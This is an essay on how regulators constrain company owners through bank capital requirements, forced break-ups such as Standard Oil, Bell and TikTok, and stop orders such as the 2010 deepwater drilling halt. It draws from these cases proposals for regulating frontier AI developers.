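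The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig argued in *The Bankers' New Clothes* (2013) that higher capital requirements cost society much less than they cost shareholders. They drew on a 1958 result by Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller, who showed that the mix of debt and equity does not by itself change how risky a business is. A $10 billion loss wipes out 10% of $100 billion of equity but only 8.3% of $120 billion. A bank's shares are therefore safer when it has more equity, and investors should accept a lower return on them.

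Shareholders do lose something, because governments favour debt in two ways. A company can deduct interest from its taxable profit, so replacing $20 billion of debt with equity in the example costs shareholders about $210 million a year in extra tax. Lenders also charge a bank less interest if they expect the government to rescue it, and a bank with more equity benefits less from that expectation because it is less likely to need rescuing. In both cases taxpayers gain roughly what shareholders lose.

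Regulators accept only part of this. In *The Next Steps on Capital*, a speech he gave as the Federal Reserve's head of bank supervision, Barr (2024) agreed that in theory a company should be indifferent between debt and equity. But he said that in practice equity costs a bank more, because of how laws and markets work and because of deposit insurance and other government support, and that the bank can pass this cost on to borrowers. The cost per borrower is small, however. If shareholders demand 10% on the extra $20 billion, however safe it is, and the bank recovers the full cost from its customers, interest rates on $1 trillion of loans would rise by about 0.15 percentage points.

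### Stricter rules after 2008

American banks entered the 2008 financial crisis with so little equity that the Treasury had to put about $245 billion into them. Afterwards regulators from the main financial centres agreed on higher capital requirements, known as Basel III. The United States adopted most of them in 2013 and later added a surcharge for its eight largest banks.

The Federal Reserve also began stress tests, in which it estimates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary severe recession. The first test, in 2009, found that ten of nineteen banks needed a combined $75 billion more capital. Since 2020 the results have set the size of a buffer that each bank must hold on top of a minimum of 4.5% of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is at least 2.5%.

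A bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on what it can pay its owners, and these tighten on a fixed schedule as the buffer shrinks. A bank with no surcharge needs 7% in total. At 6% it has used up two-fifths of its buffer and can pay out no more than 40% of its recent profits. At 5% it can pay out nothing. The same limits apply to discretionary bonuses, so senior managers are penalized along with shareholders. No official has to decide to punish the bank, and investors can work out the penalty in advance, which Alibaba's shareholders could not do in 2020.

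Aiken, Barger and colleagues estimated in the Federal Reserve staff memo *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal* (2026) that large banks have more than doubled their capital since the financial crisis, adding over $1 trillion.

### The American fight of 2023 to 2026

Three sizeable banks, including Silicon Valley Bank, failed in the spring of 2023. That July the regulators proposed to raise CET1 requirements by 16% overall for banks with at least $100 billion of assets, and by 19% for the eight largest banks. These are percentages of the existing requirement, so a 16% increase would raise a 10% requirement to 11.6%. The regulators planned to phase in the change from July 2025 to July 2028, and expected that most banks already had enough capital to comply, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen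 capital requirements* (2023).

The banks campaigned publicly against the capital rules. One television advertisement ran during a Sunday night football game with nearly 20 million viewers. It showed downcast people at work and at the shops while a narrator blamed "unnecessary capital rules" for rising prices. The group behind it, Center Forward, does not have to disclose its donors (American Banker's *Banks' fight against capital rules reaches Sunday Night Football*). The Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest banks, ran its own campaign and hired Eugene Scalia, a former labour secretary and experienced litigator, to prepare for a possible lawsuit (American Banker's *Industry says Basel rule violates law if it isn't revised*).

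Appealing to the public was an unusual choice. Pepper Culpepper's research on takeover rules suggests that companies do best when voters ignore a subject, and bank capital is easy to ignore. But the banks talked to viewers about the price of milk instead of asking for sympathy, and they found allies whom politicians were reluctant to dismiss. American Banker's *Walls are closing in on the Basel capital reforms* reports that by January 2024 civil rights groups and housing charities had objected that the proposal would make it harder for people with small down payments to get a mortgage. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, suggested "possibly just taking it back and starting over". Admati was among dozens of scholars who supported the proposal.

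The housing groups' objection had some merit, because the proposal set higher risk weights for home loans than the international agreement did. In September 2024 Barr announced a revised plan that removed the difference and eased the treatment of trading, fee income and tax-credit investments. The planned increase in capital requirements for the eight largest banks fell to 9%. Banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion of assets would be exempt from nearly all of the new rules.

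The regulators never formally proposed that version. Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, and Barr gave up the supervision post in February 2025 to avoid a legal fight over whether Trump could remove him, though he stayed on as a governor. His successor, Michelle Bowman, wanted lower requirements. In November 2025 the regulators relaxed the largest banks' leverage ratio, a cruder rule that compares capital with total assets without using risk weights. In March 2026 they proposed new versions of the other requirements.

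| Date | Step | Change in required CET1 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | First proposal | +16% overall; +19% for the eight largest banks |
| September 2024 | Barr's revised plan | +9% for the eight largest; roughly +3% to +4% for most other large banks |
| March 2026 | Proposals under Bowman | −2.4% for the largest and most international banks |
| March 2026 | The same proposals plus stress-test changes | −4.8% for those banks; −5.2% for other large banks; −7.8% for smaller ones |

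Mondaq's *US banking agencies propose sweeping overhaul of capital framework* values the 4.8% cut at about $42.1 billion. That implies a total requirement of nearly $880 billion, so the original 19% increase would have been about $167 billion. In less than three years, the proposed requirement for the largest banks changed by roughly $200 billion in their owners' favour.

Barr was the only one of seven governors to vote against the March proposals. He feared a "race to the bottom" among countries, Banking Dive reported. Senators opposed to the cuts warned in a letter, which the Senate Banking Committee (2026) posted in June, that the cuts would make big-bank failures and taxpayer bailouts more likely. Supporters replied that parts of the old rules had gone too far. Powell (2026), in *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals by Chair Jerome H. Powell*, said that some of the rules might need recalibrating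 almost two decades after the financial crisis. Aiken and colleagues thought that high requirements might have pushed some lending from banks to companies that supervisors do not watch.

On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve finalized the stress-test changes, again by six votes to one. It will average each bank's results over two years and ask for public comment on its scenarios and models every year (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). This makes the test fairer and also easier to prepare for. Bowman told Congress on 1 December that she expected a vote on the main capital rules by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). By then the banks had asked for further cuts, including an end to the requirement to hold capital against unused credit card limits (Miami Herald, *US banks to make final push on capital rule changes*).

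The campaign and the election probably each account for about half of the change from a proposed increase to a proposed cut. Lobbying and objections from housing groups reduced the increase from 19% to 9% under a Democratic president whose appointees wanted the increase. Regulators proposed a cut only under a new president. The rules they wrote after 2008 remain mostly intact, since even the 2026 proposals would leave more than 95% of the largest banks' CET1 requirement in place.

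### Switzerland and UBS

Swiss politicians had a more recent reason to be strict. In March 2023 customers withdrew money from Credit Suisse, the country's second-largest bank, so quickly that the government arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend for 3 billion francs. UBS's balance sheet is now nearly twice Switzerland's annual output, and no other Swiss bank is big enough to buy it if it fails.

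Credit Suisse met its capital requirements up to its rescue. Part of its problem was that the Swiss parent company had paid for its foreign subsidiaries partly with borrowed money. Suppose a parent values a subsidiary at $10 billion, backed by $6 billion of equity and $4 billion of debt. If the subsidiary turns out to be worthless, the parent loses $10 billion, and $4 billion of that comes out of the equity supporting its business at home. Selling a weak subsidiary to raise cash is also difficult, because a price below $10 billion uses up the parent's capital just when depositors are nervous.

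In June 2025 the Swiss government proposed that UBS back its foreign subsidiaries entirely with common equity tier 1 (CET1) capital, up from about 60%. The government estimated that the bank would need about $26 billion more CET1. UBS shares rose that day, apparently because the government had offered a long transition and investors had feared worse.

UBS fought the plan for more than a year. Newspapers reported that its chairman, Colm Kelleher, had talked to the US Treasury secretary about moving the bank's headquarters to the United States, though UBS always said publicly that it wanted to stay. By September 2026 senators were choosing between 100%, 90% and 50% (Blunschi, *UBS-Showdown im Ständerat*, 2026). Sergio Ermotti, the chief executive, said it would be "bearable" if UBS could meet part of the requirement with AT1 bonds, which a bank can write off or convert into shares in a crisis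 (Swissinfo, *Grudging UBS support for capital compromise before vote*, 2026).

The upper house chose 90% on 23 September, by 29 votes to 16 (trend's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026)). Two months later the lower house's economic committee backed the same figure by 13 to 12. *Bakslag för UBS* (Colliander, 2026) reports that UBS expects to need about $16 billion of extra capital, and that Cevian, a Swedish investment firm that was one of its most outspoken shareholders, has cut its stake. *Lex UBS* (2026) reports that UBS shares fell only slightly on the committee's decision. The Swiss Bankers Association immediately urged the full lower house to reject the figure, warning of harm far beyond the bank (finews.ch's *Bankiervereinigung* (2026)). The lower house had not voted by the end of November, and Swiss voters can demand a referendum on a new law by collecting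 50,000 signatures.

*'Switzerland has spoken'. Will UBS leave?* (Foy, 2026) said UBS's options range from keeping billions of dollars of extra capital to shrinking its foreign business. A smaller foreign business would suit the Swiss government, because a bank with fewer foreign subsidiaries is easier to rescue. Bilanz's *Diese Folgen hat der UBS-Entscheid für die Schweiz* (2026) credited parliament with defying the bank's lobbying but said parliament was putting Switzerland's competitiveness at risk.

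The threat to leave was weaker than it looked. If UBS moved to New York, Switzerland would lose tax revenue and skilled jobs, but its taxpayers would be less likely to have to rescue the bank. Legislators who worry mainly about the cost of a rescue may not much mind if the bank leaves. By contrast, a government that fears a dangerous AI model gains little safety when the developer moves abroad, because people at home can still use the model or be harmed by others' use of it.

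### Why banks obey

Capital rules would achieve little if banks could ignore them or hide their losses. Several arrangements make this difficult, but each has failed at least once.

Supervisors work inside the largest banks all year. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, an American bank regulator, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase, who could read internal documents and question staff. That year a JPMorgan trader in London, nicknamed the "London Whale", made bets that cost the bank more than $6 billion. The examiners did not spot the trades until newspapers wrote about them. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had withheld information from the examiners.

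Every American bank also files detailed accounts each quarter. Large banks submit data on individual loans for the stress tests, and the largest report their cash position daily. The reports follow a standard format, so supervisors can compare banks.

Some penalties leave officials little choice. During the 1980s, American regulators let insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover. Many made riskier bets instead, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. In 1991 Congress responded by limiting such leniency. Under a system called prompt corrective action, a bank that falls below set levels of capital must stop paying dividends and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its equity falls to 2% of its assets, regulators generally have 90 days to close it or put it under government control.

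A bank needs the state every day. It needs an account at the central bank to make payments, deposit insurance to reassure its customers, and emergency loans if they panic. In March 2023 Credit Suisse borrowed up to 168 billion francs from the Swiss central bank. Managers who may need such a loan at short notice have good reason to stay on friendly terms with their supervisors.

Supervisors who can see a problem don't always make a bank fix it. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed. Between 2018 and 2022, FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, listed 382 points for Credit Suisse to correct and rated 113 of them high or critical risks. Automatic penalties cover only the dangers that regulators measure, and neither bank had fallen below the capital levels that would have triggered a penalty. The capital rules let Silicon Valley Bank ignore losses on bonds it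 had not sold, and Credit Suisse was losing customers' trust, which no ratio measures.

### What the rules cost the owners

The rules that followed the 2008 crisis clearly make banks use more equity than they would choose. Banks chose to operate with far less before the crisis, and they have campaigned for lower requirements ever since. The 2023 proposal never constrained any bank, and the Swiss requirement does not yet.

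The owners' losses are hard to measure because regulators negotiated the post-crisis rules over several years in full view of investors, so no single day's change in share price captures the cost. UBS's figure of $16 billion is the amount of capital, not the loss. Shareholders would still own that money, but the bank would hold it instead of paying it out. If they wanted a 10% return on it and it saved the bank 4% in interest after tax, they would be about $1 billion a year worse off. That is probably an overestimate, since investors should accept a lower return on safer shares.

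The requirements have lasted more than a decade, under presidents of both parties. The pressure on Chinese platforms and individual utility decisions in Arizona were much shorter-lived.

In return for supervision, banks get deposit insurance and access to central-bank loans, and the largest can expect a rescue. Bank regulation as a whole resembles the utilities' bargain, so it isn't discipline. The increases in capital requirements do count as discipline, though, because the state was already providing this support when it made them, and they mainly reduced a subsidy that owners had received for free.

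### What AI regulators could copy

With frontier AI firms, governments lack almost everything that makes capital rules work for banks. No officials are stationed inside the firms with a legal right to see whatever they ask for, and Amodei's outside evaluators would be there because Anthropic had agreed to them. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on very large training runs in September 2024, but had not adopted the rule when Trump revoked the executive order behind it the following January. No American law sets a fixed penalty for a company whose models become too capable for its safety measures. AI firms buy their chips and electricity mostly from private suppliers, under contracts that can run for years, so officials have no way to punish a developer that is equivalent to refusing a bank an emergency loan.

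Some people have proposed tying an AI company's permitted capability to its safeguards, much as regulators tie a bank's lending to its equity. Holden Karnofsky, a researcher on AI risk, described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, a developer whose model can do a specified dangerous thing, such as help a novice make a biological weapon, must have specified protections in place before going further. Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

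Frontier AI firms' safety policies are voluntary, like a capital ratio that a bank sets for itself. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise not to train more capable models until adequate safeguards were ready. A government could put a similar promise into law, with outside testers and fixed consequences.

Regulators could begin with crude categories for AI models and improve them later, even though, as critics often object, nobody can measure safety the way accountants measure equity. The first Basel agreement, in 1988, used only a few crude risk weights, and a company loan got the same weight whether the borrower was excellent or nearly bankrupt. Banks could easily game the rules, but supervisors still had a minimum standard to enforce.

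Who measures a bank's risk matters. For years the largest American banks used their own models to calculate part of their capital requirements. Aiken and colleagues recommended scrapping those methods for ordinary lending risk, partly because standard formulas give more consistent results across banks. An AI developer that grades its own safeguards has the same incentive to be generous as a bank that measures its own risk.

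The comparison is weaker after a mistake. A bank's capital covers the losses from bad loans, but a developer's remaining safeguards can't make up for the damage once somebody has used a model to build a weapon. An AI rule would therefore need to make a company stop well before it reaches the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy tried to build in such a margin by requiring new tests each time the effective compute behind a model grew fourfold.

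A bank that falls short can also recover by selling shares, cutting dividends or making fewer loans, which usually takes months at most. An AI company may need a safeguard that nobody has invented, and money may not produce one quickly. The rule would then become an indefinite pause. Investors who would accept a slightly lower return would fight that, and the regulator would come under pressure to lower the standard until every company passed. Admati and Hellwig's argument wouldn't help the regulator much. Extra bank capital largely moves money from shareholders to taxpayers, whereas a long pause also delays useful products, such as better medicines, and no one else gets them instead.

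The sliding scale of penalties is the most useful feature to copy. Dividend limits would have little effect on a company like Anthropic, whose investors are counting on growth, but a law could restrict something the company needs, such as computing power. If its safeguards failed an outside test, it might lose the right to use part of its compute for training. That share would grow with each further failure and shrink as the company fixed the problem. Investors could estimate the cost of a failure before buying shares, and a regulator could impose a small penalty early instead of having to choose between doing nothing and shutting the company down.

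## Forced sales and break-ups

Divestiture is the forced sale or separation of part of a company. The owners of the most famous American companies to go through it mostly did well, though it sounds much harsher than a capital requirement, which makes shareholders leave more money in a bank but lets them keep ownership of all of it. In 2025 and 2026, judges refused to order divestitures at Google and Meta. Congress did order the sale of the video app TikTok, but the president then declined to enforce the law for a year.

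### Two routes to a divestiture

The slower route is through the courts. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids companies to monopolise a market, and the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can ask a judge to undo a monopoly. Being large is legal, so the government must first prove that the company won or kept its position by unlawful means. If it succeeds, the judge holds further hearings on the remedy, and both sides can appeal. The Google search case began in October 2020. The judge ruled against Google in August 2024 and chose a remedy in September 2025, and appeals were still under way in late 2026.

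Congress can instead pass a law that orders a sale. It doesn't have to prove that a monopoly exists and can act for other reasons, such as national security. The company can still challenge the law in court. Such challenges took nine months to resolve in TikTok's case and eleven years for the electricity companies that Congress ordered to break up in 1935.

The effect on investors depends on how the company separates. Suppose a company worth $100 billion splits into parts worth $60 billion and $40 billion, and gives its shareholders shares in both. A shareholder with 1% of the whole now owns 1% of each part, and the two stakes are still worth $1 billion together. Shareholders lose only if the parts earn less apart, perhaps because they no longer share costs or because the old profits came from a monopoly. A forced sale to an outsider is riskier for them, since a buyer who knows the seller's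 deadline can wait for the price to fall.

### Owners who kept their wealth

In 1906 the Justice Department sued Standard Oil, which refined most of America's oil. In May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve the company, and by December its shareholders held stock in 34 separate companies. John D. Rockefeller, who had owned about a quarter of Standard Oil, kept the same share of each. Ron Chernow's biography *Titan* (1998) estimates that his fortune rose from about $300 million in 1911 to $900 million two years later.

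The break-up doesn't fully explain the gains made by Standard Oil's investors. Drivers were buying far more petrol, and the company had been so secretive that investors had probably undervalued it. The successor companies also competed little at first, because they sold in different regions and had the same owners.

Electricity holding companies resisted much more effectively. They owned other companies, often in several layers, so a small investment could control a large business. If each company needs only half the shares of the one below it, an investor at the top of five layers can control a power company with about 3% of its capital. The layers also magnified losses, and the empire of Samuel Insull, the Chicago executive who had asked for state regulation in 1898, collapsed in 1932.

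President Franklin Roosevelt wanted to abolish most utility holding companies. They responded with one of the largest lobbying campaigns the country had seen, and Congress received roughly 250,000 telegrams and several million letters. A Senate inquiry led by Hugo Black found that the industry had paid for many of the telegrams and signed them with people's names without their consent. The Senate kept the break-up clause, which opponents called the "death sentence", by one vote, but the House voted for a weaker version. The compromise, the Public Utility Holding Company Act of August 1935, limited most holding companies to one connected system and allowed at most two layers above the operating companies.

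Many holding companies then refused to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which administered the law, and filed dozens of lawsuits. The Supreme Court upheld the registration rules in 1938 and the break-up provisions in 1946. By the late 1950s the number of registered holding companies had fallen from 216 to 18.

The SEC let companies propose their own break-up plans, and many gave their shareholders stock in the local utilities. Shareholders lost far less under the Act than they had in the crash. Utility shares rose by more than half in 1935, though the whole market was recovering and investors had feared a harsher law. In the 1940s some Wall Street firms profited by buying holding-company shares because the companies' parts were worth more than the whole.

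AT&T agreed to break up its Bell telephone system to settle a lawsuit that the Justice Department had brought in 1974. It settled in January 1982, when the trial was nearly over, and on 1 January 1984 it gave up its 22 local telephone companies, which became seven regional ones. Investors kept their AT&T stock and received one share in each regional company for every ten AT&T shares they held. The regional companies' shares beat the market over the rest of the decade. AT&T's managers had a reason to agree, because the deal released the company from a 1956 settlement that had kept it out of the computer business.

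Microsoft was ordered to break up but never did, so the effect on its owners is unknown. The Justice Department and a group of states sued the company in 1998 for protecting its Windows monopoly. On 3 April 2000, after settlement talks had failed, its shares fell more than 14%, while the Nasdaq index fell nearly 8%. In June Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ordered Microsoft to separate Windows from its other software. He also barred the largest shareholders, such as Bill Gates, from keeping stakes in both companies. This would have avoided the weakness of the Standard Oil split, which left the same owners with stakes in the separated companies.

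A year later an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law but threw out Jackson's order, partly because he had refused to hold hearings on the remedy and had criticised the company to reporters. By then, three years into the litigation, George W. Bush had been elected president, and his Justice Department dropped the demand for a break-up.

### Google and Meta stay whole

The Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, which steers users to its search engine. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta declined to order the sale. He banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he let it keep paying Apple and others to feature its search engine.

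Alphabet, Google's parent, gained about 9% the next day, or roughly $230 billion, while the American market rose about half a percent. That gain is a better measure of investors' fears than any forecast, although the share price already allowed for some chance of a mild outcome, and the gain also reflected relief about the payments to Apple. The government attacked those payments in its July 2026 appeal, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, still wants a Chrome sale, according to MediaPost's *Google Should Be Forced To Shed Chrome, Advocacy Group Argues* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the government and Google asked the court to hear them as soon as 9 December.

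The second Google case concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. The government sued in 2023, and Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had an illegal monopoly (Macpherson, 2026, *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*). The government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange, AdX, and the program that publishers use to manage their advertising space, but on 2 September 2026 Brinkema refused to order the sales.

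Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*, lists Judge Brinkema's reasons for not ordering Google to sell the business. Brinkema thought separation would be too complex and accepted Google's argument that courts do not use divestiture as a remedy for tying one product to another. She also objected that the government had not lined up a buyer, although interested companies had testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business. Google must instead let competing exchanges and publishers' software work with its own on equal terms for six years, and a court-appointed monitor will check that it does. The government had asked for fifteen years.

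The European Commission examined the same conduct and concluded that only selling part of the business would fix it (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*). It had fined Google €2.95 billion a year earlier. So the court and the Commission disagree partly about how much to trust a company that has already broken the law. Montoya notes that Google had replaced old tactics with new ones when customers complained, but Brinkema gave this little weight because she did not think a remedy had to guarantee future good behaviour. The Justice Department left open the possibility of an appeal, Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*.

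The FTC did worse against Meta. It sued in 2020 to undo the purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, which its staff had let through in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta had no monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users' time. Meta argues on appeal that friends' posts make up less than 15% of what people see on Facebook and 5% on Instagram, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). The FTC replied in October, asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

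Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the government's record on breaking up big technology companies at no wins and three losses, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come. In each case, the market had also changed before the judge ruled. Judges Mehta and Brinkema both treated AI as something that might loosen Google's hold without their help. Montoya thinks events have already proved Mehta wrong. AI is also a doubtful check on Google because Google is itself one of the leading AI developers.

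### Congress orders the sale of TikTok

TikTok had more than 170 million American users in 2024, and Chinese law could force its owner, ByteDance, to hand over their data. Trump tried to ban the app in 2020, but federal courts blocked him for exceeding his powers, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) recounts. ByteDance spent the next two years negotiating a security agreement with the Biden administration, which finally decided that the agreement would not remove the risk.

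In April 2024, Congress passed a law by large majorities requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok. If it had not done so by 19 January 2025, 270 days after the law took effect, American companies could no longer distribute the app or host its data. Companies that broke this rule faced penalties of up to $5,000 for each user they had helped to reach the app, a theoretical maximum of about $850 billion. The president could extend the deadline once, by no more than 90 days, if he certified to Congress that a sale was progressing. The sale had to end every operational relationship with ByteDance, including cooperation on the algorithm that recommends videos.

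TikTok argued that no one could sell its business in 270 days, and the government did not dispute this. The Supreme Court still unanimously upheld the forced-sale law on 17 January 2025, because keeping user data from China was an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech. The justices stressed that the holding was narrow and that a law aimed at another speaker would need its own analysis.

### A year without enforcement

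The law worked for a few weeks. TikTok shut itself down for several hours the night before the deadline, and Apple and Google removed it from their app stores. On 20 January Trump took office and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not use the extension the law allowed, which Brookings points out would have required him to certify a sale that was not happening. He granted five delays in all, according to OPB's *President Trump, Pam Bondi sued over sale of TikTok assets* (2026).

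Apple and Google did not trust the first order and restored the app only in mid-February, after the attorney general, Pam Bondi, wrote to them. In April she wrote again to these and other suppliers. The Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) collects the letters. In them, Bondi declared that the companies had not broken the law, because a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's duties in foreign affairs and national security. She also promised Apple and Google that the government was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims for the period.

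Lawyers were scathing about the letters. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* described them as permission to do what Congress had forbidden. According to Lawfare, the companies were taking a remarkable risk, since a later administration might not honour the promise. The government generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so a president who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to act on the earliest violations. Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* attributed the companies' calm to their confidence that this administration would never prosecute them.

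That confidence was reasonable because only the attorney general could enforce the law. Congress had not let states, competitors or an independent agency bring a case. An official whom the president could fire at will could therefore decide alone not to enforce the law, whereas the Arizona utility commission and the Federal Reserve each had to hold a public vote before easing their rules.

The law still had an effect. ByteDance had refused to sell for years, and it probably would not have given up control without a ban that the president could revive at any time. But because the president could postpone the ban as often as he liked, he could negotiate his own terms instead of holding ByteDance to the strict conditions Congress had written for a sale.

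### The joint venture and its investors

On 22 January 2026 a new company took over TikTok's American app. New owners hold 80.1% and ByteDance 19.9%, according to MLex's *TikTok sets up USDS joint venture under Trump executive order* (2026). ByteDance's own businesses kept some commercial functions, including e-commerce. The venture licenses ByteDance's algorithm and retrains it on American data, which is in tension with a law that ruled out cooperation on the algorithm. According to Fortune (2026), the arrangement largely follows ByteDance's 2023 offer of American data storage and an independent board, and the main difference is ownership.

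ByteDance's American investors had opposed the law from the start. Susquehanna, the trading firm Jeff Yass co-founded, owned about 15% of ByteDance (Fortune, 2024). Yass had given $61 million since 2010 to the Club for Growth, a conservative group, which sent former Trump aide Kellyanne Conway to lobby Congress against the bill (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). Trump came out against it days after speaking at one of the group's donor events. He told CNBC that he had not discussed the subject with Yass (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025, four weeks before the second delay, Yass gave $15 million to a Trump-affiliated group, his largest single contribution to any committee until then (Sludge, 2025).

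None of this proves that money bought the delays. Trump also liked TikTok because he thought it had helped him with young voters, and he was negotiating over tariffs with Beijing, which had to approve any export of the algorithm. But after the investors lost in Congress and their company lost in the Supreme Court, they got most of what they wanted from Trump, the one official who decided whether to enforce the law.

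ByteDance's investors also benefited from the sale. The largest new owners, with 15% each, are the software company Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. Another 35.1% belongs to smaller investors listed by VideoAge International. One of them, Vastmere Strategic Investments, is an affiliate of Susquehanna, which owned part of TikTok through ByteDance and now also owns some of it directly.

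The buyers of TikTok's US business will pay the US government about $10 billion for arranging the deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *US to Receive $10 Billion Fee for TikTok Deal, WSJ Reports* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Trump administration to receive $10B fee* reports that the first $2.5 billion went to the Treasury at closing. Vice President JD Vance had valued the business at about $14 billion, which would make the buyers' 80.1% share worth $11.2 billion. If they paid that price plus the fee, they thought their share was worth at least $21 billion, and nearly half of their money goes to the government instead of ByteDance. ByteDance's owners therefore probably lost several billion dollars, a small amount compared with the company's own 2025 valuation of $330 billion or more.

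Two California software engineers who own stock in the rival companies Alphabet and Meta sued to undo the arrangement on 5 March 2026, in the federal appeals court in Washington (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*). According to CBS News' *Tech investors sue Trump administration, accusing it of violating TikTok ban*, their complaint details the buyers' ties to the president, including MGX's part in a deal that used $2 billion of a Trump family company's cryptocurrency. They may struggle to show that the court can hear the case, since judges rarely review a decision not to enforce a law.

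### How much the owners lost

All four completed separations bound the companies in the end. They differ more in how long they took and in how well they lasted.

| Case | From lawsuit or law to separation | What the owners got from the state | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 5 years | Nothing | Two of the largest parts, Exxon and Mobil, merged in 1999 |
| Utility holding companies | Up to about 20 years | Nothing new | Congress repealed the law in 2005 |
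| Bell system | 9 years | Freedom to enter computing | One of the seven regional companies bought AT&T in 2005 |
| TikTok | 21 months | A year's grace and a fifth of the new company | A lawsuit is pending |

Forced sales and break-ups last longer than the measures in the Chinese crackdown or an Arizona rate case. A separation needs little further enforcement because the new companies have their own managers and shareholders, who don't want to reunite, whereas a conduct rule like the one Google now faces needs years of monitoring.

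Investors lost little in these cases, and sometimes they gained. Standard Oil's break-up still counts as discipline, because its owners fought the order to the Supreme Court and the state gave them nothing in return. Their later riches came from the motor car. The Bell settlement was closer to a negotiated deal. Managers generally had more to lose than shareholders, because they were left running smaller companies.

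### Breaking up an AI firm

No frontier AI firm has a monopoly, so a government would probably need a new law to break one up. The law could bar companies that train models from owning chips and data centres, or stop them from selling applications that compete with their customers' products. Google and SpaceX would have the most to separate. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the main effect would be on their partners.

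The simplest measure would be to make the cloud companies give up their stakes. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, worth very roughly $450 billion in early December. That is nearly five times what Anthropic's record listing raised, so selling it quickly would depress the price. Amazon and Google could instead pass the shares on to their own shareholders, as the chemical company du Pont did with most of its 23% stake in General Motors, a big customer for its paint and fabric. The Supreme Court ruled against that stake in 1957 and ordered du Pont to give it up in 1961. Congress passed a special law to reduce du Pont shareholders' tax bills.

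In November 2024 the Justice Department asked Judge Mehta to make Google sell its interests in AI companies, including its stake in Anthropic. The department dropped the demand the following March, after Anthropic had objected, because it feared unintended effects on a changing industry.

Even a successful break-up would probably not slow AI development, and it might speed it up. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by about a fifth after the Bell system was broken up, mostly because of companies outside the old system. Unlike a Standard Oil refinery, which only one successor could own, an AI model can be copied, so both halves of a divided company could leave with the same model and the government would then have two frontier developers to supervise.

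A break-up might still slow AI development. A model developer that lost access to Google's advertising profits would have to persuade outside investors to pay for its chips, and might train less. That would have been a serious obstacle a few years ago, but outside investors put plenty of money into Anthropic's listing. Break-ups can also distract managers for years, but this would delay only the companies the government split, not their competitors.

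A separation could still make a later limit on an AI developer easier to enforce. A cloud company that had no stake in the developer and earned no fees from its sales would have less reason to fight an order to cut the developer off, since it could rent its computers to someone else.

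## Orders to stop an activity, and what courts allow

An order to stop forbids a company to do something, for a set time or until it meets a condition. Unlike a break-up, it halts an activity without changing who owns the business. It is the closest precedent for a pause on AI training. Since 2010 governments have given such orders to oil drillers, airlines and nuclear power companies, and have frozen new licences for gas exporters. They lost in court over all of these except the order to the airlines, and Germany also had to pay its nuclear companies.

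### Deepwater drilling, 2010

On 20 April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and oil poured from the well for almost three months. On 28 May the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months. His order stopped work on 33 wells and froze new permits, but it did not affect the 591 deepwater wells already producing.

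Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply vessels for the rigs, sued on 7 June, and Judge Martin Feldman blocked the order fifteen days later. Congress had given the department broad power to suspend offshore work that threatened serious harm, so Feldman concentrated on the department's reasons for the order. In *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010), he noted that the department's safety report discussed wells deeper than 1,000 feet, while the order covered anything deeper than 500 feet. Officials had not considered suspending rigs one at a time until each met the new safety rules. They had also implied that seven outside engineers endorsed the halt, when five of them did not.

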